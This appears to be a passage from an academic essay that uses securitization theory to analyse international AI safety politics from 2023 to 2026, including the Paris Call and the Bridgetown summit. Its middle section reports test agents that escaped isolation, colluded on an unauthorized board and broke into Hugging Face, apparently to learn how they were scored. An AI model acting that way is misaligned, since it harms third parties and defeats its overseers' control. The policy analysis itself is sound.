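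The public was worried at first. In an online survey that Ipsos conducted for the insurer AXA in 15 countries in May and June 2023, 68% of French respondents wanted a pause in the development of AI, as did 74% of Americans and 79% of Chinese. The French commission quoted these figures in the same chapter that told readers not to be afraid. French officials therefore knew, when they changed the summit's subject, that most of the public had recently wanted more caution.

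A 2023 survey can't show whether people later changed their minds. Pollsters would have to ask the same question every year up to 2026 to find out. The limited indirect evidence does not suggest that concern collapsed. In July 2024 Pouget warned the French government that both the public and experts favored caution. California's legislators passed their bill the next month, and in July 2025 the US Senate voted almost unanimously against a moratorium on state AI laws, though many senators were concerned about child safety or copyright rather than catastrophe.

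The poll is limited as evidence of public pressure because people can tell a pollster that AI development should pause without caring much about it, and politicians pay more attention to how strongly voters feel than to how many agree. Many people may have been only mildly concerned, which would have made it easy for politicians to ignore them even if nobody had stopped believing the warning.

The idea of a lost audience fits foreign governments better. Bouverot said that wherever she went, people told her "loud and clear" that they wanted access to computing power, data and training. Pouget agreed that many countries worried most about missing AI's opportunities. Most of these countries had not been at Bletchley, so they had never accepted the warning. Once France invited them, the governments that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration became a minority at the summit.

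Shortly before the summit, Bouverot denied that the organizers had changed the global conversation. She thought it had moved on by itself since the excitement over ChatGPT, and she was pleased about this. This explanation is convenient for a host because it presents the organizers' choice of what to emphasize as a response to what others already thought. She was right that other people had also grown tired of talk about extinction, but she had been among those arguing against it since early 2024.

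### The case for a deliberate and defensible choice

The best argument for ending emergency talk is that such talk put control of AI in the hands of a few states and companies. If frontier AI is an emergency, governments can justify reporting duties, licences, secret tests and limits on models that anyone may download. A large company can afford the lawyers and engineers this requires, but a new one may not be able to. The people with access to the most powerful models also become the only ones who can judge how dangerous those models are, so everyone else has to trust the companies that created the danger.

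The French commission had good grounds for worrying about concentration. It reported that one American company had 80% of the world market for designing graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, and that three American companies had two-thirds of the market for data centres. France's competition authority, which had no part in planning the summit, also found high barriers to entry in generative AI, starting with access to computing power (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024).

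Critics with no stake in French industry, such as Khlaaf and Myers West, also object that talk of "existential" risk helped companies take over decisions that belong to the public. Bouverot noted that people in countries without a testing institute feel excluded because they cannot tell what the institutes are doing or why. This complaint is much the same as the Copenhagen School's reason for preferring ordinary politics.

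This is a good argument against emergency powers, but governments had hardly used any. The American obligations applied to American as well as foreign developers, and no country required a licence to train a model. Pouget, who took the French case seriously, also warned that France would have to convince others it was not just protecting its own would-be champions. The investments Macron announced in Paris did not help France convince them.

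The companies kept their own thresholds after the governments stopped working on shared ones, which gave them more say over acceptable risk than before. Less talk of danger therefore did not spread control more widely. The commission had recommended industrial and competition policy against concentration, along with public evaluation of the most advanced models. A government that followed this advice would have moved extreme risk into ordinary politics, where voters could argue about it. The French reason for ending the emergency framing was defensible, but it did not justify leaving loss of control out of the Paris statement.

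### The case for neglect

Neglect is most plausible for the risk thresholds, and the best evidence comes from how governments organized the summits. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) calls the series "improvised". The memo, written mostly before the Paris meeting, drew on a workshop with organizers of the earlier summits. The series had no permanent secretariat and depended on each host's ability to arrange a complicated event quickly. Velasco and colleagues feared that later hosts would know less about advanced AI safety than the first ones.

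They also warned that political attention could wane and the summits' focus could drift. They recommended keeping a small core team from one summit to the next and holding meetings in between to check on earlier promises. Without these, nobody had the ongoing job of checking what had happened to the thresholds.

When the governments announced the plan in Seoul, they said they would work with companies, civil society and academics, but did not say which office would write the proposals. Britain came closest to being responsible for the plan, but its government changed in July 2024. That December, South Korea's parliament impeached the president, who had co-chaired the Seoul summit, after he declared martial law, and the French prime minister lost a confidence vote. Trump replaced Biden in January 2025. Within nine months, each of the governments most likely to take up the task had left office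 or faced more urgent problems.

The AI Elections Accord shows how a promise can end without anyone deciding to end it. Leading AI companies signed the accord at the Munich Security Conference in 2024, pledging to limit AI's risks to elections. Kraus reports that it expired at the end of the year and that nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it. Because it expired, no minister had to oppose it and critics had no announcement to attack.

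This explanation is hard to accept because France had plenty of reminders about the thresholds. It had signed the plan in Seoul, it controlled the agenda in Paris, and two think tanks had publicly asked for progress before the summit. Macron and Bouverot also stayed in their posts when the prime minister fell. Ignoring repeated reminders more or less amounts to a decision, even if no minutes record it.

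The public evidence can't settle whether the move was deliberate. The final statement would look the same whether French officials had removed the thresholds from a draft or nobody had ever proposed including them. Bouverot's wish for no further voluntary commitments doesn't help, because she was talking about companies and the thresholds were a task for governments. Early drafts, minutes of the preparatory meetings or a list of who was responsible for what would be better evidence than any speech. Britain's lack of an AI bill is ambiguous in the same way, because the government could be trying to avoid annoying Washington or could have not got round to it.

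The move was probably partly deliberate and partly the result of neglect. France deliberately changed the subject of the summit, which left nobody in charge who cared enough about the thresholds to keep them. A strong secretariat might have kept them despite the new theme, as might a host that was keen on them, even without a secretariat.

### Whether Hansen's forms need intent

Hansen's forms of desecuritization do not require intent, because they only describe what happens to the issue. The aid agencies in Sierra Leone could silence female ex-combatants without wanting to harm them, by designing their programmes around men.

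Rearticulation requires somebody to provide a political solution, but they may have other aims. European legislators, for example, set out to regulate products and ended up addressing the fears of 2023 in ordinary law. Silencing can also be deliberate, and Wæver describes it as a possible strategy to "pre-empt or forestall securitization".

Intent matters more for the pre-emptive rebuttal that Bourbeau and Vuori add to Hansen's list. Their main example is "peaceful rise", a slogan Chinese officials used to answer American talk of a "China threat", hoping to keep it from becoming official US policy. A rebuttal makes little sense without someone who intends to answer. The French commission's chapter on "dedemonizing" AI meets this condition, as does Bouverot's explanation of the summit's name. The omissions in the Delhi declaration have no comparable statement behind them, but they can count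 as silencing whether or not anyone planned them.

Behnke and de Wilde may therefore both be right about AI, at different times. The rebuttals in Paris were active moves, but they also kept people talking about existential risk, much as Behnke would expect. Those rebuttals may have made the subject easier to leave out in Delhi a year later, when nobody needed to argue against it.

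## How well each form held when security language returned in 2026

The Delhi declaration that governments signed in February 2026 does not mention risk. Seven months later, UN secretary-general António Guterres called "runaway artificial intelligence" one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and inequality, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

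If an issue can leave security politics in four ways, some of those ways should be easier to reverse than others. The events of 2026 are a test of this.

### What each form leaves behind

Hansen's definitions describe how an issue leaves security politics, but they also imply what governments will have at hand if the danger comes back.

After stabilization, the conflict remains, so either side can return to security language at any time. The two sides still have the meetings and contacts that kept the conflict calm, and they can use these in a crisis.

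After replacement, security agencies are still working, but on a different threat, so a government can redirect them quickly. They will probably treat the old danger as they have learned to treat the new one, as something done by hostile people.

Rearticulation leaves laws, regulators and procedures. Officials can apply these to an incident and have less reason to ask for exceptional powers.

Silencing leaves governments with nothing prepared, because no office has kept working on the issue. They have to improvise or go back to what they had before the silence.

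Some of these expectations are better tests than others. The one about stabilization can hardly fail, since it allows for both renewed hostility and continued calm. The forms also describe different governments and institutions, so if the EU coped better than the summits, this may be because the EU can make laws and a summit can't. And anyone who works out the expectations after the events already knows roughly what happened.

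### What brought the danger back

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking results alarmed the American and Chinese governments. Governments already had a way to assess this danger, because the British and American institutes had both kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks. Lutnick had told the American institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks".

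The July attack on Hugging Face was harder to classify. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

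American officials had left loss of control off their institute's list of demonstrable risks. In July, a well-known company suffered a cyberattack that was also a loss of control. The incident was far less severe than the extinction scientists had warned about in 2023, but it was a real case of the risk the officials had left out.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development and stricter safety measures, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to keep investing and moving fast, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

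Politicians and officials gave these events as their reasons for acting. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said he launched an international appeal because of concerns expressed by people at AI companies (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg, host of the podcast Global Dispatches, that the Bridgetown summit grew out of worry about AI models that had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. Organizers may not give all their reasons, but here the order of events supports the ones they gave.

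### The responses from Évian to Bridgetown

The G7's 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". G7 leaders were in contact with the heads of AI companies at their summit in Évian on 17 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, presents Macron's November meeting as a continuation of these contacts.

On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). The Council can impose sanctions and authorize the use of force, so bringing a subject there suggests that it is a security issue. But a briefing creates no obligations, and the Council had already met on AI in July 2023.

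Six days later Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its measures as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A government might ask the same of a poorly managed bank. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

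Other governments issued three appeals between September and November. Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched one on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. Their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), points out that AI systems have recently got around safeguards in tests and gained unauthorized access to real systems. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

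Macron's Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November, and the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. There Guterres asked member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI's risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

| Response | Threat named | Measure | Signatories | Binding force |
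|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian-Finnish call, 21 September | AI that evades safeguards and breaks into real systems; development that outpaces oversight | Tests before release; shared incident reports; a possible international institution | At launch: 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission. By 20 November: 32 states and the Commission | None |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Failures inside AI companies, judging by the measures | Internal controls, outside auditors, board committees | Trump and six companies | None in law |
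| Paris Call, 9 November | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control | A common framework for evaluation; ways to shut models down; early warnings | 9 November: six states and ten companies. 20 November: 17 and ten. 23 November: 18 and 11 | Voluntary, with no timetable or penalties |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, 23 November | Hacking, unexpected behaviour, a transfer of power to a few companies | Talks on a risk framework; money and computing power for poorer countries | The hosts, the UN and Barbados | None |

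Sources disagree on who signed the Paris Call on its first day. According to the Canadian prime minister's office, as relayed in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), the six states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Four civil society organizations also signed, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies for the same date. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The three extra countries took part in the meeting, so Dutch officials may have copied a list of participants. The later figures are higher because the call stayed open. The count for 20 November comes from Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), and the count for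 23 November comes from Macron's video message to Bridgetown.

In all four texts, the danger comes from the technology or the companies that make it. None names an enemy state, which makes them more like the extinction statement than Vance's speech in Paris.

### Macron's change of subject

In February 2025 Macron hosted more than 1,000 guests, and 61 countries and regional blocs signed a statement that did not mention weapons or loss of control. In November 2026 he convened about 50 people, many of them by video, to discuss almost only those two subjects. The meeting looked rather like the separate process on the most advanced models that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had asked for after the 2025 summit, except that the United States and China did not sign.

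The signatories of the Paris Call promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They gave particular attention to misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to growing autonomy and loss of control. The ministers in Seoul had already named several of the same dangers. The 2026 signatories said they were building on earlier work, including the Seoul commitments and the Norwegian-Finnish call, but mentioned neither Macron's own summit nor the one in Delhi.

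The Paris Call includes quite a few of the voluntary company commitments that Macron's envoy, Anne Bouverot, had not wanted in 2024. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". They also promised to be able to shut models down, even during training and internal use. They acknowledged the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, which is easiest when anyone can download the model. Several signatories, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, publish such models.

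According to ABC Color, the French presidency called this the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. Sixteen companies had already signed commitments in Seoul, so the claim is plausible only if it means that companies and governments signed the same text.

France was also late. It did not sign the Norwegian-Finnish call at its launch, although Germany and Spain did. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautions that a missing signature does not necessarily mean opposition. The Paris Call followed seven weeks later. Five of the six states on the Canadian list for it had already signed the Norwegian-Finnish text, so on its first day Macron's initiative added only one government, his own, and its main addition was the companies.

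Macron had not given up the theme of 2025 either. The Paris Call opens by describing AI as a driver of economic, scientific and social progress, and its signatories present safety as a foundation for adopting the technology. On 2 December, 23 days later, Macron's office published another appeal, the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), on European leadership and competitiveness. Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reports that eight European groups agreed on the same occasion to work together to "win the AI race". Mistral, which had also signed the Paris Call, joined Airbus, BMW and other companies in promising to speed up their use of AI, in projects that might yield up to €150 billion a year.

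The December appeal suggests that Macron added security to his existing agenda instead of changing it, which fits well with Austin and Beaulieu-Brossard's point that politicians often securitize and desecuritize at the same time. It does not prove that the November appeal was insincere, because a government can sensibly want AI to be both safe and widely used.

The two aims could still conflict. In his message to Bridgetown, reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to get access to markets. That would put pressure on Google and Meta, which had not signed. But the EU mostly controls access to the European market for AI models, and ABC Color's list of participants in the Paris meeting includes nobody from the EU's institutions.

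### Whether the Paris Call lacks teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak, Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). She notes that there are no shared limits on risk. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor penalties.

The criticism can be checked against the July incident, since both OpenAI and Hugging Face signed the Call. If OpenAI ran the same test again, it would need a way to shut its agents down, because the promise covers internal use. But the signatories set no rule about when a developer has to shut agents down. If the agents escaped anyway, OpenAI would have no deadline for telling anyone. The signatories committed to sharing information in general, but on serious incidents they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing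 arrangements. Hugging Face could not use the Call to claim compensation, because governments have so far only recognized that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage.

The critics are right about enforcement, but they may be too hard on the content. A promise to be able to stop a model during training and internal use goes further than anything governments signed at Bletchley, and it covers tests like the one in which the attack on Hugging Face began. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare companies. Policymakers promised confidential channels for employees who want to report systemic risks. If there is a regulator, it could usefully build on these commitments.

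Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, has a different objection to the Norwegian-Finnish call. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says people are losing control of the companies, not the technology, and a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate. He says the EU and the United States could meanwhile enforce their existing laws, including those against computer crime, and hold developers liable. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

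Spielkamp's point about time is strong, but enforcing old laws is slow too. Prosecutors would have to work out who is criminally responsible when software breaks into a company and no employee meant it to. Calling for new institutions also doesn't stop anyone from enforcing existing law in the meantime. Still, it is telling that he asks for ordinary police work and liability suits, while the heads of government he criticizes compare AI to nuclear technology.

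### Whether anyone took an extraordinary measure

Resecuritization means that an issue returns to security politics. On the stricter reading, this requires measures outside the normal rules. Floyd's three situations provide a test.

None of the responses from Évian to Bridgetown involved a parliament passing a law that only the threat made permissible, or an executive receiving emergency powers. The Super Intelligence Force comes closest to her third situation, in which a state applies its existing security apparatus to a new issue, because Trump chose his top intelligence official to lead it. But American security agencies had been testing AI models in a joint taskforce for some time, so the issue was not new to them, and appointing somebody is not yet an exceptional measure.

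Some of the proposals would be more unusual if governments carried them out. Støre compared the institution he has in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Few industries have anything like it. But in the text, the signatories only ask UN members to "explore" such an institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and requires no tests.

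The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, went further by agreeing, when asked in Bridgetown, that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a laboratory's models in an emergency. She also thought that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. Mottley described the switch as "a condition of the sale", so the authority to use it would come from a contract rather than an emergency power. A small country that buys its AI from abroad may not have a better option.

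The summit's organizers played down the idea of exceptional rules. Gill said of the proposed framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation." The Berliner Zeitung describes the outcome as a political appeal without firm funding. Guterres hopes for initial pledges of about $3 billion for a fund to help poorer countries build their AI capacity, but the final text names no donors. His statement to reporters that the aim was not "to stop innovation or spread fear" also does little to prepare an audience for emergency powers.

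Red Lines, a campaign for limits on AI, urged governments to agree on international red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Nothing signed in Paris or announced in Bridgetown meets that standard.

The 2026 responses are therefore securitizing moves at most, and some don't meet Floyd's definition of one. Guterres can neither act on the threat nor order anyone else to, so his warning about existential threats is a request, like the scientists' request in 2023. Støre and Stubb could act at home, but their text makes demands of companies, governments in general and UN members, and the signatories don't commit to doing anything themselves.

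"Resecuritization" would overstate the change, because AI risk had barely reached emergency politics the first time. In 2026 it returned to about where it had been in late 2023, near the top of the politicized range. The language was stronger than at Bletchley, where the strongest term governments used was "catastrophic". But the United States and China both signed at Bletchley, and neither signed the Norwegian-Finnish call at its launch or the Paris Call on its first day. Outside those calls, the two countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which is the closest thing to a security measure between governments.

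### Who accepted the warning

Securitization also needs an audience. UN officials often cite the number of leaders who raised AI in their General Assembly speeches, which rose from three in 2017 to close to 50 in 2025 and 135 in 2026, or about 70% of the UN's 193 members.

The increase is large, but it measures attention to AI more than alarm about it. Global Issues describes the 135 as leaders who "brought up concerns over AI". Gill told Goldberg, more carefully, that 135 countries had mentioned AI, "including its risks". A president who asks for computing power and adds a sentence about safety would count. The series also skips 2023 and 2024, so it can't show whether leaders went quiet after the Paris summit or interest kept growing.

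Governments' requests in Bridgetown suggest that many of them still worried about missing out on AI. One of the two roundtables dealt with access, inclusion and languages, and participants asked for shared regional pools of AI chips. Bouverot had heard similar requests for access in 2024. Gill argued that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards, not only from frontier models. By 2026 the same governments were also willing to talk about danger, which is a real change, but few of them can influence what a laboratory in California does.

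In September, President Trump rejected guardrails for AI and wrote that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Two weeks later he signed the accord with the companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in Macron's meeting in November, but the United States did not sign.

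For international rules, this was an audience refusing a securitizing move. But Trump claimed that his own judgment made rules unnecessary, not that there was nothing to guard against. His remark is closer to Schmitt's view that the sovereign is the person who decides when the rules don't apply than to ordinary politics, which works through rules that outlast whoever is in office. In practice he used this freedom to sign a voluntary accord, so for now the result is light self-regulation.

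Other governments could still act without the American president. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective the Paris Call can be without the two countries that lead in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American laboratories, still signed it. Google and Meta had made voluntary promises to the president by signing the White House Accord, but they did not join the foreign governments in signing the Paris Call.

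### Which expectations held

The expectation about rearticulation held best. When the agents attacked Hugging Face, the EU already had a law with duties for the most capable models, and the Commission's powers to enforce it began a few weeks later. The Commission questioned the companies under that law without needing a new declaration. This was partly luck, because if a similar attack had come a year earlier, the Commission would not have had those powers. The law may also not cover tests before a model gets out. Ursula von der Leyen still signed the Norwegian-Finnish call, so having procedures in place did not make alarm unnecessary. An EU official who wants rules for American laboratories' internal tests evidently still sees a use for international pressure.

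The evidence on replacement is mixed. Britain already had its AI Security Institute to offer, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered it at Macron's meeting, according to Libnanews. But the institute had never stopped working on loss of control, so nobody had to redirect it. The American case fits the expectation better. Trump turned to the head of intelligence, who usually deals with foreign adversaries. If the new force mostly looks for Chinese models and spies, it will do little about agents that escape from an American company's own tests.

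Stabilization worked roughly as expected, but the expectation was so loose that meeting it was not much of a success. The dispute between caution and speed had persisted and resurfaced in September, this time among the heads of the companies. Technical contacts between governments proved useful. The signatories of the Paris Call gave the renamed network of institutes a role in making evaluations comparable, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, cited her country's institute while insisting that states could take different approaches. The quiet work on measurement gave politicians something to refer to, but the network had gained no power to keep a model off the market.

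Silencing left the summits with almost nothing of their own to use. The next meeting in the series was not due until June 2027, so governments responded through a video conference in Paris, an appeal in New York and a special summit in Barbados. The Paris Call drew mostly on work from before the silence, such as the G7's Hiroshima process of 2023 and the Seoul commitments, and on the institutes, which had kept working outside it.

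The clearest loss was the shared thresholds that ministers in Seoul had planned to propose before February 2025. In September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries asked UN members to explore an institution that would bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The leaders could not say what the threshold was because nobody had finished the earlier work.
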